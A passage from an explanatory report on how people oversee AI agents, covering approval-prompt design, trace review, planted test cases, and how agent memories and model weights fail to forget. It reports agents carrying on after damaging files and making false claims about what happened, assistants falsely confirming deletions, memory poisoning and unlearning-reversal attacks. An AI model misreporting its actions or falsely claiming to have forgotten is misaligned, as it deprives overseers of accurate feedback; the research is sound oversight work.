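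With such a screen, Amira would need little training to stop at the false payment. It might read: "Pay $4,000 to the account ending 7731. The account number comes from a note the agent wrote on 3 March after reading an email. The last 14 payments to this supplier went to another account. The bank cannot recall this payment."

### Prompts that show only a command

Approval prompts often show commands instead of what the commands do to the user's files, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The paper analyzed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, covering 13 agent products from February 2024 to March 2026. In 105 of the reports, failures of user review contributed to the mishandling, through automatic approvals and uninformative prompts.

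In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for both words. The user had to work out from the code that only one word would change. The prompt also included an option to stop asking for approval of the editing command, which can change any file the agent can reach.

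Short commands can hide even more. "cargo build" looks routine, but it runs scripts that other people have written, and one of these could copy the user's private login key. An agent can also delete files in many ways, so a user who has learned to watch for the usual delete command may approve a line of Python that does the same thing.

Users can't rely on the agent's own account to learn what went wrong. Among the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% described it making false claims about what had happened. Among those that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and 29% took substantial effort to repair. These shares are probably higher than in ordinary use, since few people post about mistakes they can quickly undo.

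The paper proposes using the filesystem, the software that stores and retrieves files, to show what a command did. Its prototype, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of modified, deleted and renamed files instead of guessing each command's effect beforehand, and the agent can inspect the effects too. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

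Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens sensitive files. It also can't hold back a payment or an email, which would need a similar waiting area at the bank or on the mail server. These tests don't show how carefully people read the final list. After a long session, the list could include hundreds of files, and a tired user might accept it as readily as they would approve a prompt.

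### Readable traces and false confidence

Showing reviewers the whole trace hides nothing, but people struggle to use it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web.

The first study used the agent's ordinary trace, a list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

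In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Participants took about nine minutes per wrong answer with the list, compared with seven with the flowchart and five with the cited text.

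People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong line of a price table. The flowchart showed the plan most clearly, which may be why people did worst with it.

The final design combined the list of requirements with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant screenshot. Participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong. The error counts in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

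| | Ordinary trace | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence on accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence on accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the final design, though the plausible range includes no difference, and they did not find more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

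The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a low rating could have prompted a second look. With the final design, this difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks caused this. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. The study had 12 participants, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

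Each participant spent only an hour on the study, so nobody knows whether the time saving would last. Several found the final design hard to learn. With practice they might become even faster, but they might also start looking only at the ticks.

### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues' display quotes the user's instruction at the top and states the effect of the pending action above the buttons, for example that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". It has no ticks and gives no verdict, so the reviewer has to compare the instruction with the effect. Monitoring software outside the agent supplies the statement of the effect by recording each call and tracking which files were used to make others.

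To test it, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four displays to review 12 requests, six of them unsafe. Together they made 960 decisions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
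| The same details, the instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The study doesn't report sensitivity (d′) or threshold (c), so the last two columns give values calculated from its pooled counts with the formulas given earlier. A denied unsafe request counts as a hit and a denied harmless one as a false alarm. With the short description, people denied 45% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. This gives z(H) = −0.126 and z(F) = −1.383, so d′ is 1.26 and c is 0.75. These figures are rough because pooling hides differences between the 20 people in each group.

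From the first display to the last, people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and also readier to deny requests. The greater readiness to deny did more to reduce approvals of unsafe requests. With that change alone, people would have approved about 33% of them, compared with about 45% if they had only become better at telling the two kinds apart.

Denying more requests helped in this test because half of them were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use. If 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, reviewers using the short description would let through 5.5 harmful actions and block about 83 harmless ones. With the consequence display, they would let through 2.4 and block about 140. Switching to the consequence display would be worthwhile only if letting a harmful action through did more than about 19 times as much harm as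 blocking a harmless one. That is probably true of payments to strangers' accounts but may not be true of routine edits to a draft.

People would also be unlikely to keep the same threshold when harm is rare. If it rose by 1.80, the average increase that Caruso and colleagues found for rare targets in other tasks, people would deny only about 14% of harmful actions with the consequence display and 3% with the short description.

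Most of the improvement in the study came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may not prevent any. It did save about five seconds per decision compared with the log. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

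People took twice as long with the consequence display as with the short description, and rated their workload at 43 out of 100 instead of 27. For a clerk with 50 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per prompt would add up to 14 minutes, which is worthwhile if she keeps reading. A 20-minute session with 12 requests is too short to show whether she would still read the last prompts of the day at the end of a week.

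The consequence display didn't help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in these cases, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain, and that a diagram might work better.

Participants also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, and it detected fewer cumulative ones when some records were missing. When the software misses a violation, the reviewer sees a falsely reassuring statement. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong statements, which would also show whether people open the linked evidence.

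The same software did well when it could block actions without a reviewer. One agent carried out unauthorized actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. The researchers suggest letting software block clear violations and send people the cases it can't decide, with a note of what information is missing, so that reviewers would get fewer prompts and know what to find out.

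### Explanations and forced thinking

A display can also include the system's reasons. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report in *To Trust or to Think* that explanations have generally improved people's overall performance but have done little to help them notice when the system is wrong. They think this is because weighing every explanation takes effort, so people instead form a general impression of the system's competence, and may count the mere presence of an explanation in its favour. If so, any benefit from explanations should shrink with use, as people stop reading them. An explanation is more useful when it makes checking easier, for example by pointing to the supplier's entry in the register.

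Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some worked without AI. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. In the three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

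The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestions immediately. But people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People least liked the designs that reduced this most. On average, people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more, so the method may least help those who most need prompting to think.

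A 30-second wait at each of 100 approval prompts a day would add up to 50 minutes, and the agent would be idle throughout. People who dislike a safeguard may switch it off, and many Claude Code users run their agents without prompts. An office would do better to limit the wait to a few risky actions, such as the first payment to a new account.

Asking people to decide before they see the agent's answer is awkward because an approval prompt already contains that answer. The office could hide the agent's account number until Amira types the last four digits of the supplier's account from the register. This takes a few seconds and makes her do the one check that would expose the false note. The experiment doesn't show whether forced thinking keeps working after weeks of use, and the effect may fade as people get used to the prompt. Amira could learn to copy the digits without comparing them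 with the agent's number, so software should compare them.

### Planted test cases

Airports test reviewers during ordinary work. Their X-ray systems sometimes add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag and record whether the security officer notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats seem less rare, gives officers feedback they would otherwise lack and measures their performance. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

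Officers usually catch about 80% to 90% of the planted threats, but that may overstate how well they would find real ones, because an officer could score well by learning to spot the fakes. When 51 officers rated 600 planted images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 8% for threats inside bags and 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray. The study examined only how realistic the images were, so it doesn't show whether planted threats help officers find real ones.

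The dangerous command in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers was planted. An office could also plant fake payments among those a clerk reviews, provided that software blocks them even if the clerk approves them. Making the fake payments believable is hard. A payment to an unknown company in another country would be too obvious, but a real supplier's usual invoice with two digits of the account number changed would not.

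Planted payments take little of a reviewer's time. If Amira answers 100 prompts a day and one in 50 is planted, she gets two extra prompts a day. Estimating how many she catches takes weeks. After five working weeks she would have seen 50 planted payments, and if she caught 44 of them, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. That estimate is precise enough to identify a clerk who misses half of the planted payments, but not to rank two good clerks. The office should also count the genuine payments she blocks.

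Any benefit from making harm seem less rare would probably fade if the office stopped planting cases. The office would also need to plant new kinds of false payment from time to time, because Becker and colleagues found that planted cases mostly help people find more of the same kind.

### Three months with an oversight screen

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Because they read the conversations afterwards, they could not stop a bad answer from reaching a student. Their work therefore resembles checking an agent's log more than answering its prompts.

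In the first two months, the tutors found the work repetitive (one called it "boring") and doubted that their feedback changed anything. In week 9, the researchers introduced a new screen that let tutors choose conversations by features such as length, save them for later, share them with each other, write to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once, in response to what the tutors had written.

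The tutors valued the filter most for the control it gave them, and the sharing page for a sense of community. In questionnaires after the changes, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery. But they still couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered, because it led to only one change to the assistant. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing link between reviewers' actions and their results.

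The study measured how the work felt to the tutors, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. A filter could lead reviewers to catch fewer errors if they use it to pick interesting conversations and the errors are in dull ones. It isn't clear how much time the new features added or saved. The tutors used them for only about three weeks, so the features' appeal could be partly novelty.

Amira has the same problem as the tutors if nobody tells her what happened to the payments she blocked. The office could send her the outcome of each one, which would take little effort and help her judge the next doubtful account. Reporting on every payment she approved would be less wise, because repeated messages that nothing was wrong could raise her threshold, as described earlier.

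The tutors also disagreed about what a good answer was. Some noticed that they had criticized the assistant in one conversation for what they had wanted from it in another, and asked for a common standard. The features for sharing and saving conversations helped them a little to discuss one, but only the people running the course could set it. Similarly, an office has to decide whether paying a supplier's new account counts as an error when the account is genuine but nobody has confirmed it. Until it does, Amira can't learn from any screen whether she was right to let the payment through.

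## How a deployed system is made to forget

Suppose Amira rejects the false payment and traces its account number to the note the agent wrote on 3 March. She tells the agent to forget the note, and the agent replies that it has. She chose the right note, but the agent had already used it to write a summary of all suppliers and a payment list for April, and both contain the false number. When the next invoice arrives, the agent reads the summary and proposes the same payment.

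### Four operations

The right way to make a system forget depends on where the information is. It may be in the agent's stored memory, in its context (the text the model receives with each request, including recent messages and retrieved notes), or in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A rollback can restore an earlier version of either the memory or the model.

| Operation | Who can start it | Time | What else it removes | Can anyone undo it? | How to check it |
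|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a memory entry | The user, if the product has a control for it; otherwise the developer | Seconds | Anything else in the same entry | Only from a backup or an old version | Ask about it in a new session and search for copies |
| Clearing the context | The user | Seconds | The agent's place in its current task | Only from a saved conversation | Ask about it in the new session |
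| Unlearning from weights | The developer | Weeks or longer to retrain a large model; less for approximate methods | Possibly other knowledge | Yes, if the developer kept the old weights | Compare with a model trained without the data |
| Rollback | The user or developer, if saved versions exist | Minutes to hours | All good changes since that version | Yes, if somebody kept the newer version | Confirm that the restored version predates the error |

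To delete an entry, the software finds it in the store, removes it or marks it as inactive, and drops it from the search index. Marking an entry is easier to reverse than removing it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a memory system that keeps outdated entries for auditing but hides them from ordinary searches. Hiding an entry would probably be enough for a false account number, but not for a password the agent should never have stored.

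In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting a known harmful entry from memory restored normal answers in more than 90% of a selected set of cases. When agents repaired their own memories in the *MemSecBench* tests, they failed more often by losing valid notes than by keeping harmful ones.

Clearing the context usually means starting a new session. This doesn't change the stored notes, so the agent will retrieve the false one again. If Amira only deletes the note, the number stays in the current context and the agent could write it back to memory. She should therefore delete the note and then start a new session.

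Rolling the agent's memory back to 2 March would remove the false note and everything the agent derived from it, even entries that Amira doesn't know about. It would also remove every genuine change since then, including the agent's record of what it has paid, so the agent might pay some invoices twice.

Some rollbacks are more selective and redo only the steps an error affected. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case where the wrong name for a button had spread from an agent's raw record to an extracted observation and a stored answer. Methods that deleted the faulty memories still led to wrong answers, while rolling back and rerunning the affected steps produced the right name. This is only one illustrative case, but it shows that deleting an error doesn't necessarily restore the correct information.

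### Exact and approximate unlearning

An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights. But if the office had trained the model on its old emails, the false number could be in the weights too, where no memory control would remove it.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual definition of unlearning. Let D be the training data, S the part to forget, and A the training procedure. The deployed model is A(D), and A(D∖S) is a model trained from scratch without S. An unlearning method changes the deployed model into a new one, U, which should resemble A(D∖S). Training involves chance, so the definition compares how likely each procedure is to produce any given set of models, R:

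Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

The same must hold with A(D∖S) and U swapped. In exact unlearning, ε and δ are zero, so no test can distinguish the result from a retrained model. Approximate unlearning allows a difference, and smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match.

Retraining without the unwanted data is the reference standard because that data cannot have influenced the new model. The retrained model also shows what the system would produce without that data. If three emails contain the false number and the office removes one, a retrained model may still produce the number from the other two. Triantafillou and colleagues would call removing the one email "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about the false account, which is what Amira wants.

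Retraining a model from scratch is usually too slow and expensive, according to *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). SISA makes retraining cheaper by dividing the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model, so that the developer retrains only what the deleted data affected. Even SISA is too costly for large language models, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). That leaves approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights.

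It is hard to tell whether an approximate method has worked. A common test measures how well a model's responses distinguish deleted records from records it never saw, and a score of 0.5 means they don't. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tried this test on small language models they had retrained without 200 of 1,000 records. With one set of book passages, the retrained model scored 0.257, so the test would have rejected a genuine deletion. The comparison passages came from a different pool than the deleted ones. When they were replaced with unused passages from the same pool, the score was 0.523.

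On a dataset where retraining did score close to 0.5, three approximate methods were tested in several configurations. None passed all the checks, which also covered whether the change was specific to the deleted records and whether the model still worked well. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so larger ones might behave differently.

Approximate unlearning can also be easy to reverse. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with several common methods quickly regained the information when the researchers trained them on it again, while a model retrained from scratch without it resisted better. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the deleted text by using the models from before and after unlearning. The attack recovered far more text after approximate unlearning than after retraining. An attacker could therefore use the old weights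 that a developer keeps to undo a mistake.

### What a deleted note leaves behind

Agents' memories pose a different problem, because the information is readable text but may be stored in several places. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model invented secrets, stored a summary of the conversation, and deleted the original record. They then asked one direct question. The model revealed 136 of 200 secrets, and none in matched tests where it had never received them. When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on a deleted record, the model revealed none.

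The summaries in that benchmark copied the records word for word, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary summaries keep such details. But a secret can be recovered even without a complete copy. In another test, the memory held only the three parts of a code, in separate records, and a rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

Saleh and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent writes a recovered secret back to memory. One model had revealed 76 secrets. In a new session, it revealed 64 of them again when it had written nothing back, and all 76 when it had written them back. Two other models showed little or no consistent effect.

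In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had a language model write the summaries itself. They planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, and the model copied 60 of them exactly into its notes. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone with access to all the files could still recover 70 of the 71. Some copies were in database space that the software had marked as free but not overwritten. One widely used memory tool, mem0, wrote the text of each deleted memory into a history table.

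Copies that the agent never reads are less of a risk to the office. An old database page won't cause a false payment, though it could expose a password to a thief. The supplier summary is the urgent problem because the agent uses it.

### Finding dependent entries

To find such summaries, software can keep a provenance graph, which records what entries were in the model's context when it wrote each new one. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) uses one in a system called DeLLM. Each message is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from every message in the context to the model's reply. To delete a message, the software follows every arrow from it, then every arrow from the messages it reaches, until no arrows are left.

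For Amira's agent, the arrows would run from the fraudulent email to the note, then to the supplier summary, and then to the April payment list. Arrows would also run from genuine emails to the summary. If she starts from the note, the software finds the summary and the payment list but leaves the email, which the agent could read again and use to write a new false note, so she should start from the email. The software can then rebuild the summary from the genuine emails instead of losing it.

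Searching for similar text is simpler but less precise. In a test with 20 invented people, Ohrimenko deleted every message that was similar enough to the request. With a fairly loose match, the system still answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts and lost 14% of its correct answers about other facts. The search forgot as thoroughly as DeLLM only when it matched so loosely that accuracy on the other facts fell to about 26%.

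A provenance graph can delete too much as well, because it treats everything in the context as a possible influence. Suppose each note draws on f messages and the office deletes a random share p of all messages. The share of notes lost is then about

1 − (1 − p)^f

If p is 1%, the office loses about 63% of notes that draw on 100 messages each, but only 4% of notes that draw on four. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 73.0% when the model summarized whole sessions and 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. Their system encrypts each note with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one key makes all the dependent notes unreadable, even in backups. But the only way to recover from a mistaken decision is to write new notes from the remaining messages.

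The graph can trace only the links that were recorded. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems which merge notes into summaries without recording the sources can no longer trace a summary back to its notes. A graph also misses links between separate human statements. Deleting "I live in Paris" leaves a later message from the same user about running beside the Seine, which still suggests where the user lives. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a check on a rollback or deletion covers only the dependent items that somebody has discovered.

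### False confirmations

Ohrimenko also shows commercial assistants retaining facts that a user had tried to delete. ChatGPT reused a fact after the user asked it to forget that fact. In Copilot, the user removed a fact from "Saved memories" and Copilot replied that it would not retain it, but the fact stayed in the chat history and came up again. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its earlier replies still revealed the user's city. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

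Ohrimenko's experiments measured this with two small OpenAI models and a standard memory tool. For each of 100 invented people, the system received ten facts and then a request to remove one of them. Afterwards, it still correctly answered 96% of questions about the facts it had been asked to remove with one model and 98.5% with the other. With DeLLM, the figure was 2.5% for both models, close to the 1% to 2% they got right by guessing without memory. In a second dataset, one model's accuracy on the facts to be removed rose from 89% to 95% after the requests, perhaps because each request repeated the fact.

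In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, as well as models that received the whole conversation. Their benchmark has 50 long invented conversations with 135 requests to forget. Each conversation has a copy in which small talk replaces the requests, so a system gets no credit for forgetting something it never stored. After each request, the researchers asked directly about the fact to be forgotten and tried to extract it in five other ways. They also checked whether the system still knew unrelated facts and could learn similar new ones.

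No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The measure is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole request. Each request has about 13 questions, so a system that got each one right 80% of the time, independently, would pass only about 5% of requests. But the systems also did poorly on questions that just asked for the deleted fact. The best memory system got credit for forgetting on 40.6% of those questions.

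Four of the six systems had no way to delete a stored note during a conversation, and the simplest one stored the request to forget as just another message. The researchers made every request in ordinary language rather than with a delete button, so the results provide little evidence about deletion controls.

Some systems appeared to forget by refusing to answer. One model that received the whole conversation failed 81 questions about facts it should have kept, and in 66 of them it replied that it didn't have the information. A system can also give the new value of a fact and still reveal the old one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none was credited with resisting more than 30.5% of attempts to extract the old one. So if Amira tells the agent the supplier's real account number, a correct answer to her next question doesn't prove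 that the false number is gone.

### Learning from failed deletions

When a system falsely confirms a deletion, operators lose feedback they could use to make better decisions. If the false payment comes back a month later, Amira may conclude that she chose the wrong note. Next time she might delete everything about the supplier, even though she had chosen the right note and only the deletion failed.

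The office can't tell from how often errors return whether someone chose the wrong entry to delete or the deletion failed. Suppose Amira chooses the right entry 90% of the time and deletion works in half of those cases, while in another office Ben chooses the right entry half the time and deletion works in 90% of those cases. Both prevent the error from returning 45% of the time, but Amira needs better software, while Ben needs help choosing, which the next section covers.

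A more useful confirmation would list the entries removed, the dependent entries found and rebuilt, and any copies the software could not reach. It could also include the results of test questions from a new session, though these can mislead too. Saleh and colleagues' scoring software recorded no recoveries for one model, although 77 of the model's 104 replies contained the secret, because the software was written for a different answer format from the one they had requested.

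The office could test whether deletion works separately from whether its clerks choose the right entries to delete. Amira could give the agent an email from an invented supplier that includes an account number, with payments to that supplier blocked, and let the agent write its usual notes and summaries. She would then delete the email and everything derived from it, and ask for the account number in a new session, both directly and indirectly. If the agent still produces the number, the deletion has failed, because she knows she chose the right entry. Li and colleagues describe a similar method for trained models, in which people mark their data before training and look for traces of the mark after the provider claims to have removed the data.

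## How accurately people decide what a system should forget

Even deletion software that works perfectly will remove the wrong thing if Amira chooses the wrong entry. To decide well, she has to remove everything that should go and nothing else, choose the right scope and act in time.

Suppose the agent's memory holds 200 entries, and four of them contain the false account number: the fraudulent email, the note, the supplier summary and the April payment list. Amira deletes the email, the note and the list but misses the summary, and she needlessly deletes six harmless entries about the same supplier. As with alerts, the overall share of right decisions is misleading, because she is right about 96.5% of the entries but would have been right about 98% if she had deleted nothing. Counting errors also understates the miss, because the summary alone is enough to cause the next false payment.

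Decisions also differ in scope and timing, which makes the count harder. The summary also contains correct facts about other suppliers, so the best decision is to remove one number and keep the rest. Deleting the email after the money has gone is too late to stop that payment, but deleting it before the bank's fraud team has seen it destroys evidence.

Amira can phone the supplier to check whether an account number is false. For other entries, the right decision depends on what somebody wants. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) interviewed disabled people who use AI assistants. One was happy for the assistant to remember everything as long as nobody else could open the account, while another wanted it to forget a project's details once the project was over. Both can be right about their own information. People may also want something remembered only for a while. A user of an AI companion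 in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) said of a passing mood that "one week is enough". Other people's rights can matter too, since a customer may be legally entitled to make the office erase data it would like to keep.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that an entry is harmful, C_keep the cost of wrongly keeping it and C_delete the cost of wrongly deleting it. Keeping the entry has an expected cost of p × C_keep, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_delete. Deleting is cheaper when

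p > C_delete / (C_delete + C_keep)

This is the earlier rule for the cheapest threshold, written in terms of a single entry's probability of being harmful.

Suppose that keeping a false account number would send $5,000 to a stranger, and deleting a genuine one would cost $200 in staff time and late fees. Deleting the number then has the lower expected cost if the chance that it is false is above 200/5,200, or 3.8%. Amira should therefore delete it even if she is 95% sure it is genuine, because that leaves a 5% chance that it is false.

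Another note tells the agent to withhold $20,000 from a supplier until goods arrive. If the note is genuine and Amira deletes it, the agent will pay and the office may lose the money. If the note is false and she keeps it, the office will owe $5,000 in penalties for paying late. The cut-off for this note is 20,000/25,000, or 80%. If each note has a 30% chance of being false, she should delete the account number and keep the instruction to withhold payment.

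The harm from keeping a memory entry can be hard to see. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models on chats in which a user made a passing remark about anxiety or numbers. The models turned the remark into a stored trait in 78% to 100% of cases. They then left out information that mattered for a later decision 3 to 14 percentage points more often than with no earlier chat. Most of this increase may come from having any earlier chat in memory, since the remark itself had a clear effect in only one model. Still, a user who read such a note would probably see an accurate record of something they had said, with no sign that it could make later answers less complete.

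### Hiding an entry before deleting it

Quarantine means hiding an entry from the agent until somebody has checked it. Suppose this costs $60, including a short delay and a phone call to establish whether the entry is true. Quarantining the account number is then cheaper than keeping it when p is above 1.2%, and cheaper than deleting it when p is below 70%. For the instruction to withhold payment, quarantine is the cheapest option when p is between 1.2% and 99.7%. With quarantine available, Amira would seldom have to guess whether to keep or delete an entry.

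But the agent can't use an entry while it is hidden. If Amira quarantines the instruction to withhold $20,000, the agent may pay the supplier before she finishes her call. The software therefore also has to pause any action that depends on the entry.

With a recovery period, the entry is deleted unless somebody asks for it back. This lowers the cost of a wrong deletion only if people notice the mistake in time. Suppose restoring the instruction costs $100. If the office notices 95% of wrong deletions before they do damage, the average cost of one falls from $20,000 to $1,095, and the cut-off falls from 80% to 18%. If it notices half of them, the cut-off falls only to 67%. Wrong deletions may be hard to notice, because a missing entry gives nobody a reason to look for it.

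Some users have asked for something like quarantine. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who build their own chatbots, wanted to block certain memories and reactivate them later. *Memory Sandbox* (2023), an early prototype, let users hide and restore parts of a chatbot's memory. Neither paper measured whether people made better decisions when they could restore what they had removed.

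### What users notice and delete

An assistant stores most of what it remembers about people without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.6%, among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues searched for words such as "remember", so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways.

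Most entries (84%) were directly based on what the user had said, so a user can't rely on spotting errors and has to decide whether a true statement should stay. The 65 users who had any entries averaged about 32, which takes a few minutes to read, so the number of entries was not the obstacle.

Few people seem to read the memories an assistant stores about them. When *Ghost of the past* (2024) interviewed 40 people in China, mostly students, 35 had never opened the panel for managing memories. Of the other five, three had deleted everything and two had kept everything. Neither choice shows whether the person could tell useful entries from unwanted ones. Deleting everything may still be sensible for somebody who gets little from the feature. Assistants' memories were new at the time, and habits may have changed since.

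People also misunderstand how a system's memory works. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) interviewed 18 users, some of whom thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Someone who believes this may open a new chat and assume that a false note has gone. Others thought the system trained on their chats and so absorbed them permanently, a belief that may discourage people from deleting anything. Several participants wanted timed deletion, or a notice showing which old memory a new one had replaced.

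Even careful users can't find unwanted details that an assistant has stored but doesn't show them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) told five commercial assistants personal details about invented people and then questioned the assistants about them. The memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer of these details than the assistants had stored. The audit used only two invented people, so the gap may differ for real accounts.

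Highlighting can help people find entries. *Ghost of the past* also tested a tool that showed 36 participants what a model could infer about them and highlighted the words responsible. They made more changes with it than with an ordinary memory panel, and spent about 30 seconds per task managing privacy instead of 24. A model could later infer about 22% fewer private details from their chats and memories. But participants mostly changed the highlighted text, so they might overlook an entry that the tool failed to highlight. The study also didn't measure whether people had removed the details they wanted to remove.

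### The study of what AI should forget

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about times when they had told an assistant something and later wished it would forget. From 179 incidents, they derived 15 categories of information. These include some familiar from privacy law, such as health and finances, and less familiar ones, such as negative self-image and conflicts with colleagues. The study recruited only people who had wished this, so it can't show how common the wish is.

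The researchers then gave 15 people a prepared conversation containing sensitive information and asked them to assume they didn't want it remembered. Only three found the panel for managing memory. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, a method that often fails, and two deleted the conversation. These people already knew what the system should forget, so their difficulty was in making it do so. They were using an unfamiliar app on a researcher's shared screen, which may have made the panel harder to find than it would be at home.

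The same people also tried FENCE, a system the researchers had built. The user chooses categories once, and a classifier then keeps conversations in those categories out of memory unless the user makes an exception. Twelve of the 15 found its handling of memory easier to understand than the ordinary panel's, and trust ratings rose. Mental effort did not fall significantly. The study didn't measure how often FENCE excluded what each person wanted excluded.

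On 1,300 test messages, the classifier used in FENCE recognized 82% of the sensitive categories that researchers had marked, and 68% of the categories it assigned were correct. About four-fifths of these messages were sensitive. Sensitive messages are probably rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the classifier's flags would be false. The labels also record what a message is about, not whether its writer wants it forgotten. One participant pointed out that a fictional character's traumatic past would count as sensitive, although a novelist would want the assistant to remember it.

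Participants also disagreed with excluding whole conversations, as FENCE does. One noted that a long-running chat may contain months of useful material around one sensitive remark. Another wanted to remove only the identifying details.

Xu and colleagues argue that protection should be the default, because users can add back something useful but can't easily undo unwanted retention. In terms of the cost rule, they assume that a wrong deletion does little harm and so favour a low cut-off. That assumption suits an account of a breakup much better than it suits an allergy, which the researchers mention as something a user may want remembered even if other health information is excluded.

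### Deletion by automatic rules

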